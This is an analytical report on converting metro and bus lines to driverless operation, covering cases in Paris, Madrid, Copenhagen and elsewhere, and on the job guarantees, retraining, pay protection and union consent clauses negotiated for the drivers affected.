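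Fourtune and colleagues expected automation to reduce the cost per car-kilometre by 30 per cent and to repay the added investment in less than ten years. A car-kilometre is one carriage travelling one kilometre, so this cost can fall by more than total spending does if the line runs more car-kilometres. For example, if total costs fall by 20 per cent and the line runs 14 per cent more car-kilometres, the cost per car-kilometre falls by 30 per cent.

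Martinet's earlier business case put the investment at €150 million, only €9 million more than modernising the line and keeping its drivers. Operating costs would fall by €7.5 million a year, and the return would be between 10 and 15 per cent. With that saving, the return implies an investment of roughly €50 million to €75 million, which fits the later forecast of repayment within ten years. It can't refer to the extra €9 million, which the saving would repay in about 15 months. Rail UK gives a larger cost of €600 million, probably because it includes more of the line's modernisation, such as the new trains.

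If a driver cost RATP €40,000 to €50,000 a year, savings of €7.5 million would equal 150 to 190 posts. The business case therefore depended on employing fewer people overall, even though RATP planned to move drivers rather than dismiss them. RATP still pays a driver who moves to another line, so it saves that wage only if the driver fills a vacancy it would otherwise have hired somebody for.

According to the forecast, RATP should have recovered its added investment by about 2022, but nobody seems to have published an audit showing whether it did. RATP Dev cites a UITP estimate that fully automated metros cost 25 to 35 per cent less to operate per train-kilometre than conventional ones. That estimate makes the line 1 forecast plausible but does not confirm it.

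The evidence for the benefits to passengers is stronger. During an incident on the RER A on the evening of 9 January 2012, line 1 ran 32 trains instead of the planned 16. A conventional line would have needed 16 more drivers at short notice. Martinet also expected each passenger to save 42 seconds per trip, or about 8,500 hours a day for the line's 725,000 passengers. Lower staff costs were therefore only part of the case for conversion, and a union could reasonably ask for a share of the other benefits too.

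### Line 4: the same method with a different payer

RATP started work on line 4 in 2016 and again avoided a long closure. Driverless trains ran alongside trains with drivers from September 2022 to December 2023, about two months longer than the mixed period planned for line 1. The engineering had improved with experience, and according to RATP's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026), each of the line's 1,062 platform doors worked from the morning after its installation. RATP Dev reports that peak service rose from 91 to 102 per cent of the planned level and that there were no track intrusions in 2024.

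The main change between lines 1 and 4 was who paid. RATP financed the added investment on line 1 and was to recover it from lower operating costs until 2039. On line 4, the transport authority Île-de-France Mobilités paid for everything. This reduces the operator's financial risk but gives the authority a stronger claim to the savings.

RATP Dev recommends offering staff concrete prospects before a conversion starts. Some can move into supervision, management, customer service or maintenance, and on a large network others can drive on another line. Staff can also follow an end-of-career path that fits their retirement date. RATP Dev presents these as general options and does not report how many line 4 drivers chose each one. The line 4 project is good evidence that the engineering method can be repeated, but without those figures it is weaker evidence about what happened to the drivers.

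### Line 13: more time, less room to move

In 2018, Île-de-France Mobilités asked RATP to study automating line 13, according to a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, and it voted for the automation in December 2022. In August 2025, RATP awarded Siemens Mobility the contract for the control system. Railway Gazette reports that the contract covers equipment for 66 trains, a renovated control centre and staff training. The line carries more than 550,000 passengers a day.

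New trains will start arriving in 2027, and drivers will operate them at first. The first driverless trains should run from late 2032, according to Siemens Mobility (2025), and RATP expects to finish the conversion by 2035. A driver who was 50 when the authority voted will be about 63 by then, so RATP can eliminate many posts as drivers retire.

RATP has also hired many younger people. Piechaczyk (2026), then the government's nominee to head the company, reports in *Réponses de M. Xavier Piechaczyk* that it made 4,990 permanent hires in 2023, focusing particularly on drivers and other jobs that were hard to fill. RATP hired nearly 3,500 people in 2024 and over 3,100 in 2025, compared with an average of 2,700 a year from 2017 to 2019. Many of the recent recruits will be in mid-career in 2035, too young to retire, and will need another job.

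Moving drivers to other lines will be harder than in 2012. Once line 13 is automated, RATP will have 12 metro lines with drivers instead of 14. The Paris metro is still growing, but the 200 km of new lines in the Grand Paris Express project will all be driverless. Dunant's argument that a growing network would absorb line 1's drivers no longer applies to new metro lines. RATP could offer tram or suburban train jobs, but in 2030 the trams are due to move to contracts awarded by competition, as Paris buses are already doing.

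The existing metro is due to open to competition in 2040, five years after the conversion should end. A driver who accepts a transfer in 2035 may soon have a new employer. Piechaczyk said legislation still had to set the rules for transferring tram staff and the rights they would keep. Line 13's drivers would have good reason to demand that RATP's promises also bind any company that replaces it.

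No union seems to have published demands specific to line 13. Piechaczyk's list of negotiations for 2026 includes working conditions, annual pay and profit-sharing, but not automation. RATP's staff elections, scheduled for autumn 2026, still matter for any agreement on automation, because under French law the validity of a company agreement depends on the votes won by the unions that sign it.

On line 1, the agreement on driving jobs came nearly four years before the first driverless train. With the same interval, an agreement for line 13 would come around the end of 2028. RATP signed line 1's framework agreement before placing the main contracts, but it has already placed the control system contract for line 13. If it has no framework agreement for line 13 yet, the drivers there are in a weaker position than line 1's drivers were.

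Some passengers want RATP to automate faster. One passenger association called for more automation in evidence published by the Assemblée nationale. According to the same evidence, strikes had increased demand for it.

### Nuremberg, Lyon and Marseille

Nuremberg finished converting its U2 line in January 2010, almost three years before Paris finished line 1, which RATP describes as a world first. Paris was the first to convert such a busy line, but mixed running began earlier in Nuremberg, where from 2008 driverless trains on the new U3 line shared part of the U2's track with trains that still had drivers. Instead of platform doors, Nuremberg used sensors that detect people or objects on the track.

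The Nuremberg operator, VAG, is a city-owned company under private law, so its works council could seek a social plan for drivers left worse off by the conversion. VAG also had driving jobs to offer because it kept drivers on its U1 line. Nuremberg shows that a much smaller network can be converted where employees have strong representation, but the terms its drivers received are less well known than the engineering.

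Lyon has automated more of its metro network. It converted line B in 2022 and is preparing to automate line A, which would leave drivers only on the short line C. RATP Dev took over the metro, trams, funiculars and airport shuttle in January 2025, but not the buses. A metro driver could therefore move to a tram without changing employer, but not to a bus. The operator may also change again during a long conversion.

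Marseille is converting both of its metro lines, so drivers can be moved from one to the other only temporarily. The operator, RTM, also runs buses and trams and can offer them work there. Patrick Fedele, who manages the metro, told RATP Dev that the old system was becoming hard to maintain and that success depended on preparing early for talks with unions and for changes in skills. Pierre Geneste of Lyon's transport authority also called support for staff decisive. Both men represent management, and little can be learned from their general statements about what drivers will be paid or how long any guarantee will last. Their comments show, however, that management in cities with fewer lines than Paris also regards labour relations as part of the project.

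### Why the London Underground still has drivers

London politicians have proposed driverless Underground trains several times. In 2014 Transport for London (TfL), which runs the network, presented designs for trains that could later run without drivers. During the pandemic, the national government required TfL to work on a case for driverless trains as a condition of emergency funding. The drivers' unions, ASLEF and the RMT, opposed the idea and threatened to strike. TfL has not converted any Underground line, and the new trains for the Piccadilly line have drivers' cabs.

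Converting London's deep lines would be expensive even if the unions agreed to it. The tunnels are narrow and mostly have no side walkway, so passengers leaving a stalled train may have to walk along the track. Few stations have platform doors, and many platforms curve. RATP dealt with curved platforms on line 1 in Paris, but every platform needed its own design. At Bastille, where the gaps were very large, it installed laser sensors and emergency release bars to protect anyone caught between the train and the platform doors, because there would be no driver watching to prevent such accidents.

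London's timing was also worse. RATP chose line 1 because it was the only line where all the equipment that automation would replace, except the trains, had reached the end of its life. It could move the trains to line 4, whose own trains needed replacing. TfL renewed the signalling on the Victoria, Jubilee and Northern lines between about 2010 and 2014 with systems that keep a driver in the cab. Fully automating those lines would mean replacing or rebuilding equipment with many years of use left.

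Cost seems to be the main obstacle to driverless trains, and union opposition adds to it. TfL would have to pay for all this work even if the unions agreed. If the work cost little, a government that was already pressing for driverless trains might well have accepted a strike. A strike during construction could delay the work, and the guarantees needed to prevent one would also cost money.

GoA3 is a cheaper option. Eric Peissel, of the engineering consultancy WSP, told RATP Dev that it could offer a good return on existing lines because it avoids the high cost of platform doors. But every train would still need an attendant, so most of the return would have to come from better service, lower wages or more flexible use of staff, and unions would probably resist the last two.

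### What other cities could copy

The order of events is the easiest part of the Paris method to copy. Any operator can explain its plans early, negotiate a framework before it buys equipment, and let drivers apply for the new jobs before it advertises them elsewhere. It could improve on line 1 by also settling the terms for driving jobs before it places the main orders. This has little downside if the project goes ahead, but it gives the unions a better chance of stopping it.

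Cities have less control over when a line is due for renewal. Automating line 1 added relatively little to the cost because RATP had to replace the line's signalling anyway. A city that has just renewed a line would have to wait decades for a similar opportunity, or pay much more. While it waits, it can train drivers for other work and make clear to new drivers when it hires them that their line may be automated.

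Drivers whose line is automated have more driving jobs to move to in a larger network, but each conversion reduces the number. Paris could move line 1's drivers to 14 other metro lines, and Nuremberg still had the U1. Lyon will soon have only one short line with drivers, and Marseille will have none. Drivers on a city's last conventional line will need a different promise from those on the first line converted, based on retirement, other work or money.

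## Job guarantees, retraining and pay

Some drivers retire or resign every year, so a promise of no dismissals costs an operator almost nothing if it has enough time. An operator with less time must find other work for the drivers it no longer needs or pay them to leave. The cost of most other terms therefore depends on how many surplus drivers remain when the last manually driven vehicle stops running.

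### How far attrition goes

Take an operator with 1,000 drivers, of whom 6 per cent leave each year. If it replaces none of them, the number left after *t* years is

**drivers left = 1,000 × 0.94ᵗ**

About 830 drivers remain after three years and 610 after eight. If automation leaves work for 600, an operator with three years to adjust has about 230 drivers too many, compared with only ten for an operator with eight years. The size of the surplus depends as much on the share of drivers who leave each year as on the time available.

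| Share leaving each year | Drivers left after 3 years | Surplus over 600 posts | Drivers left after 8 years | Surplus over 600 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 913 | 313 | 784 | 184 |
| 6% | 831 | 231 | 610 | 10 |
| 9% | 754 | 154 | 470 | None (130 short) |

An annual rate of 6 per cent is realistic only where a fair number of drivers resign. Witsell and Onofrei forecast that nearly a quarter of the workforce will need replacing in ten years, which works out at a little under 3 per cent a year. A job guarantee may also lower the rate, since drivers who feel safe have less reason to look elsewhere.

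If the remaining service expands by 2 per cent a year, the 600 posts become 637 after three years and 703 after eight. The three-year surplus falls to about 190, and the operator with eight years has to start hiring again.

Early retirement also helps, but some of the money goes to people who would have left without it. Suppose 100 drivers accept an offer worth €60,000 each, and a third would have left within the three years anyway. The operator has then spent €6 million to reduce its surplus by 67 drivers, or about €90,000 for each additional departure.

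All these calculations assume that the operator stops hiring drivers on the first day, but a line needs its drivers until it converts. If the operator cuts all 400 posts together at the end of the eighth year, it will by then have 610 permanent drivers for 1,000 posts and must cover the gap with overtime or fixed-term contracts. Converting one line at a time makes the gap smaller. Drivers on fixed-term contracts usually have no job guarantee, so an operator can keep its promise to permanent staff and still let hundreds of people go.

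A hiring freeze also excludes people who would have applied for jobs. An operator that kept 1,000 drivers would hire 60 a year, or 480 over eight years. With a freeze it hires none, and afterwards it needs only 36 a year. These applicants have no vote on the agreement. The International Transport Forum notes that seniority may protect older workers better than younger ones, and a freeze is an extreme case of this. But if the operator hired 20 drivers a year during the eight years, it would finish with 140 too many instead of ten.

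### The cost of keeping surplus drivers

If the operator with 230 surplus drivers keeps them all until attrition has removed the need for cuts, the surplus falls to about 180 after one year and then to 134, 90, 49 and 10 over the next four years. The operator would pay for roughly 690 surplus driver-years in total, or about €35 million if a driver costs €50,000 a year.

Removing 400 posts saves €20 million a year before the cost of supervisors and equipment. The guarantee therefore uses up 29 per cent of the gross saving in the first six years and almost nothing afterwards. Dismissing the 230 drivers with a year's pay each would cost €11.5 million, which is €23 million less than the guarantee. The operator recovers part of this difference if the surplus drivers do useful work, for example as stewards on the newly automated line.

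### How a guarantee runs out

A Danish dispute shows how much the wording matters. It concerned customer service staff who checked tickets on Arriva Tog's trains. It did not involve driverless vehicles. Arbejdsretten's *faglig voldgift FV2024-535* (2025) contains the arbitrator's decision and the evidence.

In November 2019 the company wanted changes to working time and supplements. In an email, management valued the concessions it proposed to staff at 582,000 kroner a year. As part of the final package, the company guaranteed that it would not dismiss customer service staff because of efficiency measures until the 2023 timetable ended on 9 December 2023. The number of customer service staff rose from 28 to 40 by 2022. Then the company changed hands, and on 10 December 2023 it dismissed 16 of them.

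The union argued that the guarantee lasted until March 2024, because another line in the same one-page agreement allowed either side to end the agreement only after the 2023 timetable and with three months' notice. The manager who drafted the page testified that he had copied the notice line from a template by mistake. The arbitrator found that the two sides had never discussed protection beyond the 2023 timetable, and ruled for the employer.

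She did not have to rule on the company's other argument, that "efficiency measures" meant only those agreed in 2019 and that it had dismissed the 16 because of later financial losses. This argument could matter more in other cases, since a transit operator could make it after a fall in passenger numbers. A stronger clause would cover dismissal for any economic reason. Because metro projects are often late, it would also run from the conversion, for example until five years after the last train with a driver.

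Madrid's metro has a guarantee with a similar weakness. The metro company is preparing to run Line 6, its busiest, without drivers from 2027. Its 2025–2027 collective agreement, as published by the union Solidaridad Obrera (2025), guarantees at least the existing number of permanent full-time contracts until 31 December 2027. The guarantee may end within months of the first driverless train, when the company will know how many drivers it no longer needs.

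The guarantee also protects the total number of jobs, so the company can employ fewer drivers if it employs more people in other jobs. It applies only within the limits of the regional budget law. Under that condition, the 2025 budget law has already suspended two other benefits in the agreement, the staff's life insurance and pensioners' travel passes.

The Madrid agreement, however, treats young people better than a hiring freeze would. If it has the budget, the company has agreed to hire at the highest replacement rate the law allows, currently 120 per cent, or six recruits for every five people who leave. Many of the recruits will replace staff who take partial retirement. Those staff must retire fully once they qualify for a full pension, which makes departures easier to predict. The company also agreed to start selecting new drivers and station staff in 2026, so newcomers can still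 enter the occupation despite the automation of one line.

### Copenhagen's bus drivers

When attrition is too slow to prevent dismissals, training can delay them. In September 2019 Copenhagen opened a driverless metro ring, and the bus authority cut driver-operated bus routes that would have competed with it. Arriva's bus company estimated that about 100 of its drivers were at risk of dismissal.

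The drivers' branch of the union 3F, Arriva and a training centre set up a six-month training programme, according to ETF. It was open to all of Arriva's bus drivers, who received 85 to 100 per cent of their pay while training. They could study foreign languages or IT, or take lessons for a truck licence. Colleagues who would otherwise have been surplus drove in their place.

Keeping 100 drivers at work this way for six months requires 50 driver-years of training, which costs 42 to 50 driver-years' wages. If a driver costs €50,000 a year, that is €21,000 to €25,000 for each job at risk, plus the cost of teaching. This is less than paying an idle driver for a year, and the drivers gain new skills.

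But at a leaving rate of 6 per cent a year, a company would need about 3,300 drivers for ordinary departures to absorb 100 in six months. The scheme still made sense because both sides expected a shortage of drivers in the region, and a driver with a truck licence could also leave the bus industry.

*Bustilpasning til Cityringen* (Witte, 2017), a conference paper from the bus authority Movia, describes the wider adjustment. The paper is dated 2017 but covers events up to 2019. Movia first expected to remove 218,000 timetabled hours and 59 buses from four operators, with the loss of around 200 driving posts. Politicians later reduced the cut to about 180,000 hours and 42 buses. If job losses fell in proportion to the hours, about 165 posts would be lost.

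The operators delayed time off in lieu and training until after the cut, so that otherwise surplus drivers could cover for colleagues. Movia also planned to pay some drivers to help passengers at bus stops in the first weeks. Witte expected natural departures to absorb the great majority of the surplus, but was writing before the final result was known, so a few drivers may have been dismissed.

Movia began talks with the operators in spring 2017, more than two years before the opening, but met the drivers' route representatives only in May 2019. The early notice gave the operators time to plan their staffing. The drivers, who already knew about the cuts from public debate, had worried about dismissal for much of that time.

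### Madrid's ticket sellers and train drivers

Madrid took much longer to move its ticket sellers into new work. Its metro began replacing ticket offices with roaming "commercial supervisors" when Line 12 opened in 2003, according to Comunidad de Madrid's *Metro culmina su plan de mejora de atención al usuario* (2017). The last 92 stations changed over on 1 April 2017. The supervisors help passengers use the machines, give directions and report faulty equipment.

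Agreements for 2001–2004, 2005–2008, 2009–2012 and 2016–2019 all contained clauses on reorganising this work. ETF reports that they covered how staff would move to the new jobs, the type and length of training, and the use of tablets. Each agreement dealt with one stage, so the unions could see how the company had treated staff at the first stations before accepting the next one.

All the metro's unions agreed to the final change. The regional government, which owns the company, promised that the metro would not reduce staff and would hire 590 people by the end of 2019, 350 of them as supervisors. The full network would have 1,650 supervisors, according to Comunidad de Madrid's *La Comunidad amplía y unifica el horario de apertura de 800 accesos* (2017).

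Spreading the change over 14 years helped a great deal. If 6 per cent of the ticket sellers left each year, only 42 per cent of those employed in 2003 would have remained in 2017. Even at 3 per cent, more than a third would have gone. The new job was also fairly close to the old one, in the same stations and with the same passengers. The case is good evidence that an operator can phase out an occupation without a round of dismissals, but weaker evidence of what happens when an operator has to convert a whole driver-operated line in a few years.

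In June 2026, according to Comunidad de Madrid (2026), Madrid's metro started training 117 existing employees for the automated Line 6: 27 managers, 25 controllers and 65 line operators who help passengers and can drive a train if needed. It chose them through a skills assessment. The regional government does not specify how many had been drivers.

Metro de Madrid plans to move Line 6's drivers to extensions of lines that keep their drivers, and has agreed this with the unions, according to its *Incremento de la capacidad de transporte*. Lines 1, 3, 5 and 11 are due to be extended. The company presents the released drivers as one of the project's benefits, because it would otherwise have to recruit for the extensions. As in Paris, redeployment works best for the first line automated. The company wants to use the same model on other lines when their trains need replacing, and the collective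 agreement already foresees automating Line 8.

### How displaced workers fare after retraining

Copenhagen and Madrid kept people in work, but nobody seems to have published what the affected staff earned a few years later. The best evidence on earnings comes from American studies of other workers who lost long-held jobs.

In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow people who had spent at least six years with an employer. They compared those who left firms in steep decline with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers were still earning about 25 per cent less several years later. Many had found new jobs, but at lower pay than they had built up with their old employer.

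The same three economists later studied displaced workers in Washington State who enrolled at community colleges. A full academic year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 per cent for men and 13 per cent for women. Technical and mathematical courses raised earnings more, while less technical ones had little or no effect. The workers chose whether to enrol, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers allowed for differences in motivation.

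A driver earning €36,000 who takes a 25 per cent pay cut loses €9,000 a year. If retraining raises the remaining €27,000 by 9 per cent, the driver recovers about €2,400, just over a quarter of the loss.

A 2018 study by Benjamin Hyman examined Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal programme that retrains workers whose employers suffer from foreign competition. Government investigators decide which groups of workers qualify, and some are stricter than others. To keep differences in motivation from skewing the results, Hyman compared similar workers whose applications had gone to lenient or strict investigators. Those who qualified earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade.

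In a large randomised trial of the main American job programmes, job seekers who were offered money for training as well as help from an employment adviser earned no more over the following 30 months than those offered only the help. Thirty months may be too short for a long course to raise earnings, and some people in the comparison group found training elsewhere.

These findings favour redeployment with the same employer over dismissal with a training grant. A driver who becomes a line operator keeps the same employer and their seniority, and so avoids most of the causes of the 25 per cent loss. If a small bus company has no other job to offer, training is worth more when it leads to a technical qualification and a known vacancy. The Danish customer service staff fared better than the Pennsylvania workers. The manager recalled, though not with certainty, that the company withdrew two of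 the 16 dismissals and that only about four people had no job when their notice ended.

An employer has good reason to pay for training in skills it will use, but less reason to pay for a truck licence that helps a driver leave. The International Transport Forum recommends tax incentives and shared funding from governments, employers and individuals, with support aimed at those who need it most.

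### Protecting a driver's pay

A job guarantee is worth much less if the new job pays badly. Suppose a driver earning €36,000 moves to a job that pays €30,000, and pay in both jobs rises by 2 per cent a year. The cost of protecting the driver's wage varies greatly with the method used.

| Form of pay protection | How long it lasts | Total cost per driver |
|---|---|---|
| The employer makes up the difference in full, for a fixed time | 3 years | €18,400 |
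| The old wage stays frozen until the new job's pay catches up | Nearly 10 years | €31,500 |
| The driver keeps the old wage and all later rises for drivers | 20 years, to retirement | €145,800 |

Freezing the old wage is a common compromise, but the driver bears part of the cost as prices rise. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, a wage frozen at €36,000 buys 16 per cent less in the tenth year than in the first.

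Madrid's metro has protected pay differently for different groups of staff. The collective agreement, as printed in Boletín Oficial de la Comunidad de Madrid's *Resolución de 10 de mayo de 2025* (2025), keeps a personal supplement for employees who would have lost out from a change in the pay structure in the late 1990s. Later pay rises cannot reduce it. After another change in 2008, managers and technicians received a supplement that shrinks if they move to a better-paid post, although part of it becomes permanent over time. Neither supplement was designed for automation, but the first shows that such promises can last more than 25 years.

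The definition of pay is just as important, because drivers often earn a good deal from nights, Sundays and overtime. In Madrid, staff receive the night bonus only for hours they work between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and it does not become part of their permanent pay. A driver who moves to a daytime job on the same base salary can therefore take home less. Protecting average earnings over the previous year would avoid this but cost more.

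An operator can also protect drivers' base pay by regrading jobs before anyone moves. Madrid's 2025 agreement puts train drivers and station supervisors on the same new pay level, which pays €1,500 a year more than the old one. A driver who becomes a station supervisor therefore keeps the same base salary without a supplement. Paris similarly gave its first driverless-line supervisors a higher grade.

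### Sharing the savings

Unions ask for a share of the operator's gains as well as protection against lower pay. An employer can spread this money across the workforce, as in Madrid. According to Comunidad de Madrid (2025), the agreement that set the terms for Line 6 includes a 5 per cent pay rise, costing €17.8 million in 2025, or about €2,500 for each of the 7,200 employees. All six unions on the company's works committee signed it, including the drivers' union.

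Besides consent to automation, the employer gained an easier way to run extra trains at weekends and big events, and permission to provide more customer service remotely at quiet stations. The agreement also contains a commitment to industrial peace until the end of 2027, which covers the years when a strike could most damage the conversion. Because the company obtained all of this in a single deal, nobody can say what share of the savings from Line 6 went to staff.

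Staff can take their share as time off instead of money. Madrid cut the working year from 1,635 to 1,620 hours, starting in 2026. With 1,000 drivers, a cut of that size creates work for about nine more. But creating enough work for all 230 surplus drivers in the earlier example would require cutting hours by more than a quarter. According to ETF, Deutsche Bahn and the union EVG developed a more flexible arrangement that lets employees choose extra holiday instead of a pay rise.

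If the savings are uncertain, a fixed sum favours whichever side estimates them better. A levy on each driverless hour automatically raises more money as the driverless service grows. In the Munich bus example, having one supervisor for every five buses saved about €9.40 an hour, so a levy of €1 would give workers roughly a tenth of the saving. The levy could pay for training and pensions even after most drivers had left the company.

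### The West Coast docks in 1960

The best-known deal of this kind comes from cargo handling rather than passenger transport. By the late 1950s, dockworkers on the US West Coast had won rules that limited the weight of each load and set the size of work gangs. Some rules required them to take cargo off a truck driver's pallet and stack it again. Employers wanted to abolish these rules and bring in machines. The dockworkers' union, the ILWU, led by Harry Bridges, decided that it could not hold back the machines forever and should exchange its consent for benefits while it still had bargaining power.

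The union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement in October 1960. The employers paid $5 million a year, for a total of $29 million (about $300 million in today's prices) by mid-1966, including money from an earlier interim deal. In return, they could change working methods and buy machinery, as long as the work stayed safe and did not become too hard for any individual.

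The agreement promised fully registered dockworkers that they would not be laid off and guaranteed them a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their work. It also paid men to retire. A man who retired at 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension, and those who left earlier could draw the money earlier.

In *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), the economist Paul Hartman found that the employers saved far more than they paid under the agreement. Trade also grew so much that the fully registered men never needed the income guarantee. When the agreement expired, they shared the unspent money, about $1,200 each.

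The guarantee excluded partly registered "B men" and casual workers, who did much of the heaviest work and had no vote in the union. As containers spread, people who might have become dockworkers found far fewer jobs. Even some protected members came to feel that the union had given up its work rules for too little in return. The next contract, in 1966, let employers hire crane drivers permanently instead of getting them through the union's hiring hall, which weakened the system that shared work equally. Anger over this contributed to a 134-day strike in 1971 and 1972.

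Transit unions can learn from the price of the ILWU's deal as well as its structure. The union accepted a fixed sum before anyone knew how much the machines would save. A levy on cargo would have paid more as productivity and trade grew. East Coast dockworkers won such a levy in the 1960s, a royalty on containers that still pays them a yearly sum. The port of New York also guaranteed registered men an annual income. Employers there spent years paying men who had little to do, because trade moved to new terminals and containers removed much of the work. A similar guarantee cost employers almost nothing on the West Coast, where trade was growing.

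### The East Coast contract of 2025

The East Coast union, the ILA, made a different choice in its latest contract. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it reached a six-year agreement with the employers' group USMX, which members approved in February 2025. Base pay for experienced dockworkers rises from $39 to $63 an hour over the six years, an increase of 62 per cent, or about 8 per cent a year. The union also announced that its members would again receive all container royalties.

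In 1960 the ILWU gave up control over machines in exchange for money and security. The ILA won higher wages and kept its restrictions. Its contract still rules out full automation and sets staffing conditions for partly automated equipment. The employers gained labour peace until 2030 and a clearer way to introduce some new equipment, but they must pay the higher wages whether or not that equipment saves anything.

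The ILA could ask for so much because its members could close every major port from Maine to Texas. Metro drivers in a big city have similar power until their line is automated, but bus drivers whose employer is short of money do not. High wages also make automation more attractive. At $63 an hour, replacing a job with a machine saves employers 62 per cent more than at $39, so they will have a stronger reason to challenge the restrictions when the contract ends.

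### Insiders and public money

Critics object that deals like these protect people who already have good jobs and disadvantage others. Passengers and taxpayers pay for idle drivers or wages above the normal rate, young people lose job openings, and self-employed taxi drivers receive no comparable protection. In the earlier example, the €35 million spent on 230 surplus drivers could have paid for many extra buses. The money also doesn't go to those who need it most, since metro drivers usually earn more than many of their passengers.

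Much of this is true, but dismissing drivers also costs the public money. A driver who loses a quarter of their earnings pays less tax and may claim benefits. More importantly, there may be no savings without an agreement. If the 400 posts save €20 million a year, a dispute that delays the project by 21 months loses as much in savings as the whole guarantee costs. Passengers would also wait longer for the better service. The guarantee costs nothing once enough drivers have left or retired, while the savings continue for decades.

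That reply works for guarantees to current drivers, but much less well for guarantees of a fixed number of jobs. A guarantee to a current driver ends when the driver retires, while a fixed number of jobs costs the same every year, even if there is no useful work for the staff. A county review of Miami's Metromover found too many staff fifteen years after displaced bus drivers had moved there, which suggests how a guarantee to individual drivers can turn into a guarantee of a fixed number of jobs.

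Young people have the strongest complaint, because an employer can keep every promise in an agreement to current drivers and still offer young people nothing. Madrid's hiring commitment addresses part of this complaint, but only because the metro is growing. In a shrinking network, the union would have to accept lower severance or weaker pay protection for its current members to keep apprenticeships open, and no future members take part in the negotiations to argue for apprenticeships.

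## Union consent and minimum crews

The agreements in Madrid and Copenhagen let employers abolish posts while protecting the people who held them. Some unions have tried to keep the posts instead. A consent clause forbids automation unless the union agrees. A minimum crew rule requires a set number of staff aboard, regardless of how much driving they do. Both can protect future recruits, whom a job guarantee doesn't cover, but an employer that can't remove staff has no savings to share.

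| Term | What the employer may do | Who can lift it early |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | Automate, and cut posts as people leave | Employer and union together |
| Consent clause | Automate on terms the union accepts | The union, by agreeing |
| Minimum crew rule in a contract | Automate the driving but keep staff aboard | Employer and union together |
| Minimum crew law | Automate the driving but keep staff aboard | The legislature |

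A minimum crew law protects posts more firmly than a contract term does, but it is much less useful in bargaining because a union can't give up a law, as it can a contract term, in return for something it wants more.

### The Columbus clause

The best-known consent clause covers buses in Columbus, Ohio. The Transport Workers Union (TWU), which has about 165,000 members in American transit, rail and aviation, won it from the Central Ohio Transit Authority (COTA). The *Memorandum of Agreement* (2024) between COTA and TWU Local 208 bars COTA from using autonomous vehicles of any kind, including trains, without first negotiating with the union and "obtaining the Union's agreement". Any autonomous vehicle COTA does use must have a qualified operator aboard whom the union represents.

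Other parts of the clause would fit a managed transition. COTA may not introduce technology that directly or indirectly causes layoffs or cuts in pay or benefits. If technology creates new operating or maintenance jobs, the union's members fill them and COTA pays for the training. Disputes go to arbitration.

COTA also needs the union's agreement before it contracts with private companies for most kinds of passenger service. Without that term, it could avoid the clause by hiring a robotaxi company to run its on-demand service. The position of remote supervisors is less clear, because the bargaining unit excludes supervisors and managers, but new operating jobs and related tasks belong to its members. An arbitrator might have to decide whether monitoring buses from the control centre is union members' work.

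The union has much less say over other operational matters. For example, COTA must discuss timetables with the union but makes the final decision if they disagree. The contract also bans strikes while it is in force, so without the clause the union would have little leverage if COTA announced an automation project during that time. The general duty to bargain is less certain protection, because METRO Magazine reported that labour boards and courts had yet to rule on whether the decision to automate is itself a mandatory subject of bargaining.

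Even with the union's consent, the requirement to keep an operator aboard removes the financial case for automation, because COTA would pay extra for equipment and save nothing on wages.

COTA gave up little when it signed, because nobody was then selling a full-size bus that could run a city route without a driver. According to Axios' *Self-driving buses?*, which reported the deal in March 2024, the union had been fighting driverless vehicles in Ohio since 2017, soon after Columbus won a $50 million federal grant that included a plan for driverless shuttles. COTA's spokesperson told Axios that the authority saw technology as a way to improve safety and efficiency, not to replace its workforce. The contract also raised operators' pay by 5 per cent in 2024 and 3 per cent in 2025, so the union doesn't seem to have accepted low wages in exchange for the clause.

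The contract runs from 27 December 2023 to 15 December 2026, and neither side seems to have announced a renewal by early December 2026. American employers normally have to keep existing terms while they bargain over new ones, so the clause is unlikely to lapse on the expiry date. COTA doesn't seem to have asked for the union's consent to any project, so the clause is apparently untested.

### Few signs of copies

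The Transport Workers Union (TWU) intended the clause for contracts in other cities too. Its technology task force and the presidents of its local branches drafted the wording together, according to the union's *TWU Tech Newsletter*. TWU president John Samuelsen told Axios in 2024 that the union was negotiating the same language "in every city" and that nearly every transit company's contract would come up for negotiation within 18 months. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Houston were among the first targets.

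Nearly three years later, transit contracts with the same veto are hard to find. In December 2025, members in Philadelphia approved a two-year contract with a 3.5 per cent raise, stronger pension funds and better health benefits for new employees (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Miami-Dade County (2026) lists the changes in its 2026–2029 contract with the TWU, including longer parental leave and a new health insurer, but nothing on automation. In October 2026, the Transport Workers Union (2026) announced that the same Miami branch had secured an "autonomous vehicle safety deal", which could fall well short of a veto.

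A dispute in Akron, also in Ohio, suggests one reason for the slow spread. Bus operators and other transit workers there voted 294 to 2 against a proposed contract with no raises for 2024 or 2025 and much higher health premiums, according to the summer issue of the Transport Workers Union's *TWU Express* (2026). After they authorised a strike, the employer agreed to a six-year contract with raises totalling 21 per cent. The union's announcement of the deal mentions pay and a signing bonus but not automation. A union branch fighting over three years of wages may not want to use its bargaining power on automated buses that its employer has no plans to buy.

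### Conductors on the New York subway

Most New York subway trains have a crew of two, a train operator who drives and a conductor who works the doors and watches the platform. The long-running dispute is over whether a train needs the conductor, and nobody is proposing to remove the train operator as well.

In 2005, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, took conductors off some trains on the L line. The TWU's New York branch, Local 100, challenged this, and an arbitrator ruled that the MTA had broken the contract. One-person trains still run on the shuttles and on parts of the A, G, M and 5 services, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains* (2025). Local 100's president says the contract prohibits "further unilateral expansion" of one-person operation, as My Hometown Today's *Hochul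 rejects union-backed $10M bill requiring two-person subway crews* reports. The MTA therefore has to negotiate before it can remove more conductors.

The union also sought a law requiring a conductor on any subway train with more than two cars. The legislature passed the bill (New York Assembly, 2025) in June 2025, with only two legislators voting against it. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December, arguing that it would cost up to $10 million a year, reduce service and limit the benefits of new trains and signals, according to Progressive Railroading's *Hochul vetoes two-person crew mandate for NYC subway trains* (2025).

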